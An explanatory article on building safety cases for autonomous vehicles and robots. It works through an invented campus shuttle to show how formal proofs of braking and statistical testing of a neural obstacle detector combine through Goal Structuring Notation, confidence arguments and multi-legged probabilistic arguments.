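# Combining proof and statistical testing in safety cases for autonomous systems

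## What a proof shows, what a test shows, and why a safety case needs both

A safety case sets out the reasons, and the evidence behind them, for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. The usual wording, "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case", comes from British defence procurement and appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry. For automated vehicles, the British standards body BSI uses theGPhrase "acceptably safe" in its vocabulary entry *safety case* (2023), which implies that some risk remains. Engineers use the wider term assurance case when the argument is about another property, such as security. The practice grew out of industrial disasters, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform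 fire of 1988. It has since spread to driverless cars. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and road trials among the ways to do this.

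The safety evidence for autonomous systems (vehicles, aircraft and robots that make decisions with little human oversight) usually includes both proofs and tests. Engineers can prove mathematically that some components behave as intended. They can only test others, especially those that interpret camera images, on a sample of situations. A proof covers every case, but only within a model. Testing is needed to check behaviour in the real world, and it covers only the cases somebody ran. A safety case therefore needs both, but how to bring the outputs of different techniques together "remains an open question", according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop on the subject (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026).

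In an invented example, a small driverless shuttle carries passengers around a campus at up to 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Its obstacle detector is a neural network, a program that learned its task from example images. The detector reports what is in the road ahead and how far away it is, and a separate, hand-written braking controller uses those reports to decide when to brake. Engineers have proved the controller correct and tested the detector on 4,602 obstacles, none of which it missed. The operator wants to conclude that the shuttle does not hit obstacles.

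### What the proof establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually by computer, that a model or program meets a specification in every case the model covers. The specification states the required behaviour precisely. The shuttle's specification is that whenever the detector reports a stationary obstacle 18 m or more ahead, the shuttle comes to rest before reaching it.

The 18 m covers the shuttle's stopping distance. Up to half a second passes between the report and the brakes taking effect, during which the shuttle travels up to 5 m at 10 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes v²/2b = 100/8 = 12.5 m, where v is the speed and b the braking rate. The total is 17.5 m, so a report at 18 m leaves half a metre to spare.

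Real theorems of this kind exist. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover to show that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if its controller chooses anything other than braking or standing still only when the distance to the obstacle exceeds

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Here A is the robot's maximum acceleration and ε is the longest time between control decisions. A shuttle already at top speed has A = 0, so the expression reduces to v²/2b + εv, which gives the 17.5 m above. This straight-line distance is easy to calculate, but the prover also had to show that it suffices on every curve the robot might steer, however many times the control loop repeats. Because v, b and ε are symbols, the theorem holds for all their values, whereas a test covers one robot at one speed.

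If an obstacle can move towards the robot at speed V, Mitsch and colleagues add V(ε + v/b) to the distance, again taking A as zero. For a pedestrian walking towards the shuttle at 1.5 m/s, that adds 4.5 m, for a total of 22 m. The guarantee also weakens to what they call passive safety, which means that if there is a collision, the robot was standing still when it happened.

All of this depends on the proof's assumptions. According to the same paper, formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware) with one of the best-known software proofs, warn that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". In *What the Proofs Assume*, they list what their own proof takes for granted, including some 340 lines of hand-written assembly code,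 the start-up code, and hardware that works as the model predicts. They regard the list as a strength because checking a few explicit assumptions is far less work than checking thousands of lines of code. But assumptions about the physical world have to be checked by some means other than proof.

According to *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017), to trust a system we need to believe that its requirements capture what the customer wants, that its assumptions describe the world correctly, that its specification satisfies the requirements, and that its implementation satisfies the specification. A computer can help to prove the last two because they relate one document to another, or code to a document. Whether a road really allows 4 m/s² of braking is a question about the world, so somebody has to measure it.

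Experience in aviation suggests that mistakes about the world are more dangerous than failures to verify software. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements, although the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis (automatic inspection of the code) and testing, and uses very little formal proof. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

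### What 4,602 tests without a failure establish

Statistical testing means running a system on a sample of situations drawn as they would occur in use, to estimate or bound how often it fails. The operational profile is the mix of situations and their frequencies. The test oracle is the person or program that decides whether the system behaved correctly in each test. A demand is a situation that calls on the system to act, such as an obstacle in the road for the shuttle's detector. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand.

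Software can be given a probability of failing, even though a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when those inputs will turn up. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) expresses this uncertainty in the world, which statisticians call aleatory. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that software experts once objected to such probabilities because a program always does the same thing with the same input.

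There is also epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the world. The detector has some pfd, but an assessor does not know its value and can only hold stronger or weaker beliefs about it. Confidence is the probability an assessor gives to a claim being true, and doubt is one minus confidence. So "the pfd is below one in 1,000, with 99% confidence" contains two kinds of probability, the first about obstacles and the second about the assessor's knowledge.

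The standard calculation links the two. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, set it out as follows. Write p for the unknown pfd, and suppose that before testing the assessor treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). If demands are independent, a system with pfd p gets through n of them without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem says to weight each value of p by that probability and rescale so that the total is one. The assessor's belief after the test then has density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and adding it up from 0 to a target p₀ gives

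confidence that p is below p₀ = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

For a target of 0.001 and a confidence of 0.99, 0.999ⁿ⁺¹ must be no more than 0.01. This means n + 1 must be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.999, or about 4,602.9, so the smallest whole number n can be is 4,602. Classical statistics, which uses no prior, requires one more demand.

If the detector misses one obstacle, the total number of demands needed rises to 6,635. If the miss comes on the 1,000th demand, engineers must fix the fault and then run 5,635 more demands without another miss.

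A pass is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If the shuttle met 20 obstacles a day, a pfd of one in 1,000 would mean a miss every 50 days on average. Littlewood and Wright call it "dangerously misleading" to treat 99% confidence as close enough to certainty, because the remaining 1% covers every pfd from one in 1,000 up to certain failure. They prefer to ask how likely the system is to survive a stated period of use. With the uniform prior, the probability of no failures in the next m demands, after n without failure, is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A detector that has just caught 4,602 obstacles without a miss therefore has only about an even chance of catching all of the next 4,602.

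Even these figures rest on assumptions. The oracle must be perfect, recording a failure if and only if one occurs. The demands must be representative, each arising in the test with the same probability as in use, and they must be independent of one another. Littlewood and Wright had in mind software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, which came close to meeting all three assumptions. Both sides accepted that the utility's simulator produced realistic demands and that each response could be judged correctly. Real demands on a reactor come so far apart that one hardly affects the next.

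A shuttle is a harder case. If people label the test images by hand, an obstacle that both the labeller and the detector miss is never counted. A test run in a dry summer does not represent conditions in November. 4,602 images cut from the video of 40 drives are also far from 4,602 independent demands, because a detector that misses a grey bollard in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

### Why the two results do not add up

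Even if all those assumptions hold, the operator cannot conclude that the shuttle avoids obstacles, because the proof and the test may be about different events.

The proof assumes that the detector reports an obstacle at 18 m or more. The test recorded no missed obstacles, but unless the oracle checked the distance, an obstacle first reported at 10 m counted as a success. On the road, the shuttle would travel 5 m before the brakes took effect, brake over the remaining 5 m and hit the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s. Both results would still be correct, because the specification does not say what the controller must do after a report at 10 m, and the detector did find the obstacle.

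Closing this gap is straightforward once someone has noticed it. The engineers change the oracle so that any obstacle not reported by 18 m counts as a miss, and run the test again. This takes a good deal of work, and nothing in the proof or the original test result would have shown them that it was needed.

Rain can also invalidate the proof's braking assumption. On a wet road the shuttle might manage only 2.5 m/s² of braking. It then needs 5 m for the delay and 100/5 = 20 m to stop, 25 m in all. It would hit an obstacle reported at 18 m, which is within the proved range, at about 5.9 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes braking at 4 m/s². Rain may well blur the camera too, so that the detector reports obstacles later when the shuttle needs more distance to stop.

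With the oracle corrected and the shuttle confined to dry roads, the two results can be combined. Together they support the claim, with 99% confidence, that the shuttle hits fewer than one in 1,000 of the stationary obstacles it meets at speeds up to 10 m/s on roads like those in the test. That claim is respectable but lacks the certainty of the proof, and the 99% is too high if the assessor has any doubt about the assumptions. Bishop and colleagues note that such doubt is hard to quantify and likely to need expert judgement.

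### Why autonomy sharpens the problem

Engineers cannot prove the detector correct as well, because they have no complete specification to prove it against. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what makes an image an image of a pedestrian. Burton et al. (2019) observe that machine learning is attractive for this same reason, since it infers the task from examples and needs no detailed specification. Engineers can verify narrower properties of a neural network, but Farrell and colleagues list scale and the limited range of properties that can be expressed among the current obstacles. Including the camera in the controller's proof is also difficult. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) identifies modelling sensor data and perception accurately as a fundamental challenge for formal methods.

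Whether a missed detection matters depends on the rest of the vehicle. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching another that has stopped. The approaching car's software keeps track of an object through brief gaps in detection and loses it only after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses then lead to a crash. Because a single missed frame is harmless in this scenario and a crash takes 14 in a row, an error rate per image, the figure that developers most readily have, is not a pfd. Burton and Herd (2023) report a continuing debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for camera-based obstacle detection at all. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, but the system ran in a simulator and under deliberately minimal operating conditions.

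Perception therefore has to rely on testing, which is weakest on rare events. If one kind of obstacle makes up one in 10,000 of those the shuttle meets, and the detector misses it every time, there is still about a 63% chance that none appears among 4,602 representative test obstacles. The detector would then pass, and the bound of one in 1,000 would still be true, but the shuttle would hit every such obstacle on the road. Farrell and colleagues note that test data can under-represent some cases, such as people carrying umbrellas, and can lack road furniture introduced after the data were collected. Tighter bounds require much larger samples. Showing a pfd below one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes some 46,000 clean demands, and one in a million takes 4.6 million.

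Older industries ran into the same limit. Bishop and colleagues report that experts on Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor could not agree that the evidence for its protection software supported a probability of failure on demand of one in 10,000. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system without software that could support a stronger reliability claim. The shuttle, as described, has no backup for its detector.

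## How safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation join the two kinds of evidence

The claim that the shuttle hits fewer than one in 1,000 stationary obstacles depends on a proof, a test and several conditions. Someone who reads only the two technical reports will struggle to tell which condition belongs to which result. Safety engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, sets out the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

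GSN has six main elements. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one. A solution refers to a piece of evidence, such as a test report. A context defines the setting in which a claim applies. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the author's reason for a goal or strategy. A context or assumption applies to the element it is linked to and everything below it, whereas a justification applies to that element alone. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument".

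### The shuttle's argument, node by node

In GSN, the shuttle's argument needs nine nodes.

| Node | Text | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The shuttle hits fewer than one in 1,000 of the stationary obstacles it meets | – |
| Context | Dry campus roads like those in the test, at speeds up to 10 m/s | Top goal |
| Strategy | Argument over detection and braking | Top goal |
| Detection goal | The detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 stationary obstacles, where a miss is any obstacle not reported by 18 m | Strategy |
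| Test solution | Results of the test on 4,602 obstacles | Detection goal |
| Braking goal | Whenever the detector reports a stationary obstacle 18 m or more ahead, the shuttle stops before reaching it | Strategy |
| Delay assumption | The brakes take effect within half a second of the report | Braking goal |
| Brake assumption | The brakes slow the shuttle by at least 4 m/s² | Braking goal |
| Proof solution | Machine-checked proof of the controller | Braking goal |

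The proof and the test meet at the strategy. If the braking goal is true, the shuttle never hits an obstacle that the detector reported by 18 m. Every obstacle it does hit must therefore be one that the detector missed:

P(hit) = P(hit and reported by 18 m) + P(hit and missed) ≤ 0 + P(missed) < 1/1,000

The zero comes from the proof, and the one in 1,000 comes from the test. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, in *Combining Software Evidence* (2005), call this linked support, because each goal covers a different part of the claim above it and the argument needs both. In convergent support, each piece of evidence addresses the whole claim by itself. If somebody finds an error in the shuttle's proof, the test alone cannot support the top goal, because it contains no evidence about braking.

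The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* generally ranks formal proof above statistical analysis, and statistical analysis above review, as ways of linking evidence to a claim. This ranking helps when engineers can choose between methods for the same claim. The shuttle's engineers have no such choice, because nobody can prove the detection goal, and the figure in the top goal comes entirely from the test.

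The calculation also depends on "reported by 18 m" having the same meaning in both goals, and so far it does not. The test's oracle checks that the detector reported each obstacle while the obstacle was at least 18 m away, but it does not check the distance reported. A detector that overstates every distance by 2 m could therefore pass the test. A controller that waits until the reported distance falls to 18 m would then react with the obstacle only 16 m away, and the shuttle would hit it at about 3.5 m/s. The engineers can prevent this mismatch by counting a report as a miss if it overstates the distance by more than the proof's half-metre margin.

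The position of a condition in the diagram also determines which goals it limits. The proof assumes dry roads because of the brakes. If the engineers linked "dry roads" only to the braking goal, the top goal would appear to cover wet weather, although neither result supports it there. If they link the condition to the top goal, it applies to both branches, so the test must also represent dry roads.

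Assumptions in GSN are unsupported by definition, so a reader of the diagram cannot tell from the brake assumption whether anybody has measured the brakes. The engineers could replace it with a goal, "the brakes slow the shuttle by at least 4 m/s² on dry campus roads", and put brake measurements underneath as a solution. Physical testing would then support a premise of the proof as well as the separate detection branch.

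The table has no place for the 99% confidence from the test. Weaver and colleagues point out that a goal is a proposition, so even a claim about a failure rate is either true or false. People disagree about whether anyone can calculate a confidence figure for a whole argument, but engineers can at least write down their reasons for believing each part.

### Confidence arguments

In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed putting the reasons a sceptical reader should trust a safety argument into a separate confidence argument. The safety argument would then contain only claims about the system and its hazards. They complained that people writing safety cases put anything that might be relevant to safety into one diagram, which became long and rambling and made weak points hard to see.

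The two arguments connect at assurance claim points, which appear in the diagram as small black rectangles on the links. One kind marks the link between a goal and its subgoals, and concerns whether the subgoals are enough to support the goal. The shuttle's engineers could record the problem with overstated distances at this kind of point. A second kind marks a link to a context or assumption, and a third marks a link to a solution.

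At each point, the engineers first give grounds for believing the link. They then identify the gaps in their knowledge, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits, and show that the remaining gaps are acceptable. A gap is acceptable if evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the argument would barely change if the claim were false. For a solution, the engineers must do this twice, once to show that the evidence is trustworthy and once to show that it is appropriate to the claim, which is generally harder.

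The engineers could show the trustworthiness of the shuttle's proof by having a second program recheck it and by keeping a record that the proved controller is the version installed. The proof's appropriateness depends on whether its model matches the vehicle. If nobody knows how much the brakes weaken with wear, that deficit belongs at the link to the brake assumption. The engineers cannot dismiss it as unimportant, because at 10 m/s the guarantee fails once braking drops below about 3.85 m/s², only 4% under the assumed value. Hawkins and colleagues list four remedies for a deficit: change the design, restrict the system's use, add independent evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument. A restriction works well here, because with the speed limit cut to 9 m/s, the shuttle stops within 18 m as long as braking stays at or above 3 m/s².

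The test needs its own confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues list ways test evidence can mislead, such as a faulty oracle, results corrupted before analysis, and testers unknowingly testing the wrong version. Testing the wrong version is a particular danger with neural networks because developers retrain them. After retraining, the 4,602 results describe a detector that is no longer on the shuttle. To show that the test is appropriate, the engineers must argue that its obstacles are representative and independent.

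The argument is also very sensitive to labelling errors, because 4,602 obstacles are enough only if the detector missed none of them. The engineers would have to look for contrary evidence, for example by asking a second team to label the images without seeing the first team's labels.

Some deficits affect both branches. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a weakness. The shuttle's two lines do, because both the theorem and the test's oracle use 18 m, which the engineers calculated from a delay of half a second. If the real delay is 0.7 seconds, the shuttle needs 19.5 m to stop. The detector can still pass the test by reporting an obstacle at 18 m, and under the proof that is early enough, but the shuttle hits the obstacle.

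SCSC has since added assurance claim points to the notation as an extension. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes similar "operational claim points", which connect the design argument to a separate argument about how people run the system. The shuttle's safety argument needs an operational claim point at its dry-roads context, because someone has to take the shuttle off the road when it rains.

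There is little evidence that confidence arguments improve safety cases. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method on a hypothetical insulin pump, where one of the deficits is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. They report clearer and smaller safety arguments, but they base this on what they call preliminary experience rather than a controlled comparison. They also concede that justifying every link in a large safety case may be impractical, so engineers will have to choose which ones to examine.

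### Unpacking a proof inside the safety case

The shuttle's proof occupies a single node in the table, which does not show what the proof assumes. Denney and Pai criticise this practice as "black-box evidence" in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*. They write that safety cases usually refer only to a formal tool's result, which gives little basis for judging whether the result is trustworthy or suits the claim above it. They propose turning the reasoning inside the tool into GSN as well.

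Denney had already worked on this with spacecraft software. Basir (2010), in *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code*, was concerned that proofs are complex and may depend on unjustified assumptions. Basir built safety cases from machine proofs of guidance code for NASA's Project Constellation, and of code that estimates a spacecraft's orientation in deep space. In both projects, a program called a code generator had written the code from a higher-level description. Engineers rarely certify code generators because certification is expensive and has to be repeated for each project and each version of the tool.

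In 2011 Basir, Denney and Fischer, in *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*, combined proofs with other evidence in a safety case for a spacecraft module that works out position and orientation. One requirement was that the software convert navigation data into a coordinate system centred on the Earth. A tool called AutoCert checked the generated code against a formal version of each requirement, and other software assembled most of the GSN argument from the results. The argument has four levels:

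- The top level sets out the general conditions of the proof. Among them are the assumptions that idealised arithmetic and the scheduling of processes do not undermine safety.
- The next level links the English requirement to its formal version. A human reviewer confirms that a signal in the design corresponds to the right variable in the code.
- Below that, the argument follows the code. It relies on library functions, and for these the evidence is a set of tests whose results an expert has inspected.
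- The lowest level covers the theorem prover's work and its axioms, the statements it accepts without proof. One axiom concerns what happens to coordinate frames when a matrix is transposed. The engineers test it against a reference program, which an expert should also inspect.

In this safety case, the proof depends on testing. A prover treats an axiom as true of every matrix, but the tests try only some, so the conclusion is no more reliable than the tests and the expert's inspection. Unlike the shuttle's tests, these check whether individual functions and axioms are correct. They give no failure rate because they do not sample situations as they occur in use.

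The top level also includes two limits of the proof that the word "verified" alone would not convey. The proof shows only partial correctness, meaning that the code gives the right answer if it finishes, not that it finishes. It also does not cover real-time behavior. A proof with those limits could not support the shuttle's braking goal, which requires a response within half a second.

Denney and Pai applied the idea to the autopilot of the Swift, an unmanned aircraft. The safety case already contained the claim that the software correctly computes the control value for the ailerons (the hinged wing surfaces that roll the aircraft) during descent. The engineer enters a formal version of the claim, then runs AutoCert from inside AdvoCATE, a program for building safety cases. AutoCert infers which facts must hold at particular lines of the code. It uses these facts to generate logical formulas,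 called verification conditions, that together imply the claim, and passes the formulas to automated theorem provers.

AdvoCATE then uses the output to fill in a pattern, a GSN template with blanks. The pattern starts from the claim that a property holds at a given place in the code and divides it repeatedly until each remaining piece is a verification condition with its own proof. If AutoCert cannot divide a claim further, the pattern provides for a person to inspect it instead. Finally, AdvoCATE attaches the finished argument below the original aileron claim, so a reviewer can follow the links from that claim down to each proof.

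This partly answers the criticism, because the reviewer can now see the steps and assumptions. But the reviewer still has to trust AutoCert, and Denney and Pai leave the argument for the tool itself to future work. Basir and colleagues had raised the same problem with code generators, where checking the output with a verifier only shifts trust from the generator to the verifier. A person also has to write the formal version of the aileron claim, and if the formula is wrong, the tool will still produce a detailed, well-organised argument for it.

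Unpacking a proof also makes the safety case larger, which is the problem Hawkins and colleagues wanted to solve. Denney and Pai suggest letting readers collapse the details and open only the parts they need. They present confidence arguments as complementary to their method. A safety case can include an unpacked proof to show how the tool reached its result and a confidence argument to explain why the remaining gaps are tolerable.

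### Tool chains that keep the argument up to date

A safety case can become wrong when engineers change the software but leave the old proof in the diagram. To prevent this, several recent projects rebuild the evidence whenever something changes. Two of them start from RoboChart, a language in which engineers draw a robot's software as state machines (diagrams of its modes and the events that move it between them). Software then turns these diagrams into mathematical models for checking. The model checker FDR searches for forbidden sequences among the sequences of events that a model allows. Another model checker, PRISM, calculates how likely an outcome is in models whose events have probabilities.

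In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) connect RoboChart to FDR, PRISM and the theorem prover Isabelle. An engineer enters each requirement in a template such as "when this event occurs, that event shall also be seen". The software translates the requirement into a formula, runs the appropriate checker and puts the result under the matching claim, replacing any older result. Failed checks also go into the safety case, marked as failures.

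The four case studies are a mail delivery robot, the high-voltage controller of a painting robot, the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle, and a robot that removes screws from laptops. The models are small, with 5 to 25 states each, and there are 12 checks in total. Translating the requirements and inserting the evidence took less than 0.7 seconds per case. Most of the human work is filling in the templates, which takes 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. Yan and colleagues estimate that this saves engineers 3 to 10 minutes on writing each formula and 1 or 2 minutes on updating each claim. By these estimates, the first pass saves almost no time, and the benefit comes when the model changes and the checks can be rerun without new typing. If a check fails, an engineer still has to open the checker and find out why.

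*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a plugin called PRISM2GSN and applies it to an illustrative robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four waypoints, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties to check, the plugin runs PRISM and writes a new GSN argument. Each property gets its own goal, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. Engineers must still manually link the results from FDR4 and label the claims that need monitoring in use. The monitoring itself is future work.

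Nobody has measured the probabilities in the PRISM models. The mail robot's model, for example, gives each available move the same probability, and the inspection robot's model has an adjustable probability of entering a forbidden zone. PRISM correctly calculates what follows from these numbers, but somebody would have to estimate them by observing real robots before the results could serve as statistical evidence, as the shuttle's 4,602 obstacles do.

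An automated valet parking system is more like the shuttle. It combines a learned obstacle detector with a planner and an emergency brake, and its main requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) place the safety of the components and of the whole system under one top goal. For the whole system, a program searches simulated traffic for scenarios in which the car fails. This is a good way to find faults, but because the search deliberately targets failures, it cannot show how often they would occur on the road. The pattern also uses only goals and strategies, so it has no context or assumption nodes in which to record the conditions of a proof.

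These projects show that engineers can write down how different kinds of evidence are joined, trace the join from a claim to a result and keep it current, but not that the reasoning is sound. Yan and colleagues compared their generated formulas with ones that experts had written earlier and got the same passes and failures. That is a useful check on the translation, but it cannot show whether the requirements were the right ones or whether the model matches the robot.

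A traceable argument can still go wrong. In the parking project, Sorokin and colleagues show the code that connects the testing program to the safety case. The code adds the claim about testing as soon as the program returns its files, without checking what they contain. Those files list scenarios in which the car failed, so the claim can be correctly linked to evidence that may count against the car's safety.

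Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one of the inspection robot's properties as a guarantee that critical radiation always sends the robot into emergency mode. Their formula instead requires that, with probability one, the robot will at some point be in emergency mode while radiation is critical. A robot could satisfy this formula even if it ignored the first critical reading and obeyed the second. A robot that never met critical radiation would violate it. Rerunning PRISM after every change would not expose the mismatch, because PRISM checks only the formula.

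A person can find such errors by trying to prove the argument wrong. SCSC recommends reviewing GSN arguments this way, and the 2021 rules include notation for recording challenges to a claim. Hawkins, who helped devise confidence arguments, now argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that a better process will improve safety cases more than new notations and tools. In the paper's method, engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe. For the inspection robot, they could ask whether a robot can pass the check and still drive on through critical radiation.

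## How much a proof adds to a test: the two-legged argument in probability theory

The shuttle's proof and test support different goals, but engineers can also use a proof and a test to support the same claim about the same software. Each is then an argument leg, one of several separate lines of argument for one claim. Engineers hope that if one leg has a hidden flaw, the other will still support the claim. For the shuttle, they would prove the braking software correct and also run it through thousands of simulated stops.

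The UK Ministry of Defence wrote this idea into its rules for military software, Defence Standard 00-55, which came out as a draft in 1989 and as an interim standard in 1991. The interim version made formal methods mandatory across what Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, called a large and influential industrial sector. It was controversial, and *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes it as a forum for the fears and aspirations of Britain's safety-critical software engineers. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) says the full version, *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), was the first standard to require a software safety case explicitly, and lists proof, statistical testing and multi-legged arguments among its key features. The ministry declared the standard obsolete in 2005, but people kept downloading it, and *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*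 (Jolliffe, 2014) reports a decision to bring it back.

Engineers had used multi-legged arguments for years, including at Sizewell B, without a formal theory of what the second leg adds. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) made a tentative start on such a theory in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*.

### A simple bound

An assessor might want to show that some software has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below one in 1,000. If the test's assumptions hold, 4,602 demands without a failure leave a doubt of 0.01 about that claim. But if the assessor is only 99% sure of those assumptions, the doubt is about 0.02, and no amount of further testing will bring it below 0.01.

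A proof can help with this. If the formal specification captures what the engineers need, a successful proof means the software has no faults, so its pfd is zero and the claim is certainly true. Doubt remains only where the proof's assumptions fail:

doubt ≤ d × P(only the proof's assumptions fail) + P(both sets of assumptions fail)

The bound treats the claim as false whenever both sets of assumptions fail. Suppose d is 0.1 and each set has a 10% chance of failing. The test alone leaves a doubt of 0.19, and the proof alone leaves 0.10. If the assumptions fail independently, the two legs together leave 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.019, which is 0.19 × 0.10.

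If the two sets of assumptions always hold or fail together, the same formula gives 0.10, and the test adds nothing to the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood think some dependence is likely. An engineer who discovers that the test conditions did not match real use has reason to wonder whether the team understood the problem, and so whether the formal specification is right.

### The network and its assumptions

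Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model. It is a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows from each one to those it directly influences. Apart from a node for accepting or rejecting the claim, there are five quantities:

- the software's true pfd, which nobody can observe
- whether the formal specification is correct
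- whether the test oracle is correct
- whether the proof succeeds
- whether the test runs without a reported failure

Arrows run from the specification to the pfd, the oracle and the proof result, because a team that gets the specification wrong is more likely to build worse software and a worse oracle. The pfd influences the proof and test results, and the oracle also influences the test result.

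In Littlewood and Wright's model, a proof attempt against a correct specification may fail on perfect software or succeed on faulty software, and the assessor chooses the probability of each error. If the specification is wrong, the proof always succeeds. With a correct oracle, software with pfd s passes n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. A wrong oracle never reports a failure. Littlewood and Wright call the assumptions about wrong specifications and wrong oracles conservative, because they give a leg no credit for catching bad software when its specification or oracle is wrong. They also assume that the test demands represent real use perfectly, which they admit is unrealistic.

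The analysis covers only the case in which the proof succeeds and no test fails. A single genuine failure would refute the proof's claim of perfection, leaving only the test to support the argument. Such a failure would also be unacceptable in the British nuclear industry, regardless of the statistics.

Write Z for the state of the specification and O for the state of the oracle. After both successes, the assessor's belief that the pfd is s is proportional to

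Σ P(Z, O) × P(s | Z) × P(proof succeeds | s, Z) × P(no failures | s, O)

where the sum runs over the four combinations of right and wrong. Everything the assessor believes about shared mistakes is in the term P(Z, O).

### What happens when one mistake affects both legs

One of Littlewood and Wright's examples shows how much that term matters. The specification has an 80% chance of being correct. The software has a 50% chance of being perfect if the specification is correct and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Imperfect software has an average pfd of one in 1,000. The proof makes no errors when the specification is correct, and the test consists of 4,602 demands.

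Of 10,000 imagined systems that match these beliefs, 8,000 have a correct specification. Of those, 4,000 are perfect and pass both the proof and the test, and the other 4,000 fail the proof. The remaining 2,000 systems have a wrong specification, so they all pass the proof. By luck, 400 of them are perfect, and the other 1,600 are faulty and can be caught only by the test.

If the oracle is right for all 1,600, about 285 of them pass the test, and about one of those has a pfd above one in 1,000. The assessor accepts about 4,685 systems in total, so the doubt is 0.00022. If the oracle is wrong for all 1,600, they all pass, and about 589 have a pfd above the target. The doubt is then 589 out of 6,000, or 0.098.

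Between these extremes, let u be the probability that both specification and oracle are wrong, and w the probability that only the specification is wrong, so that u + w = 0.2. Then

doubt = (0.368u + 0.00066w) / (0.55 + u + 0.178w)

The assessor can have 20% doubt about the specification and 20% doubt about the oracle at both ends of the range. How often the oracle is wrong when the specification is right makes no difference in this example, because the proof has already ruled out faulty systems in that case. The overlap between the two mistakes alone raises the doubt more than 400-fold.

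### How much the second leg adds

Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example starts from less optimistic beliefs, with a 65% chance that the specification is right and a 50% chance that the oracle is. The proof or the test alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. Together they leave 0.045, almost two thirds less.

Multiplying the two doubts would have given about 0.014, which is too low partly because it counts the assessor's initial confidence twice. The example's starting beliefs imply a doubt of about 0.20 before any evidence, and each leg alone reduces it only to 0.12. If the two results were independent once it was known whether the claim was true, Bayes' theorem would give about 0.073.

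The published 0.045 is lower still, for a reason the paper misdescribes. Littlewood and Wright describe a positive association between a right specification and a right oracle, with a covariance of 0.075. But the probabilities they print have a covariance of −0.075, and these reproduce the published doubts. In the printed version the oracle is wrong 62% of the time when the specification is right, but only 29% of the time when the specification is wrong, so each leg is less likely to be flawed when the other is. One would expect the opposite from a team that has misunderstood its problem. Recalculating with a covariance of +0.075, and the same overall chances for specification and oracle, gives a combined doubt of about 0.091, so the second leg removes about a quarter of the doubt left by the proof alone.

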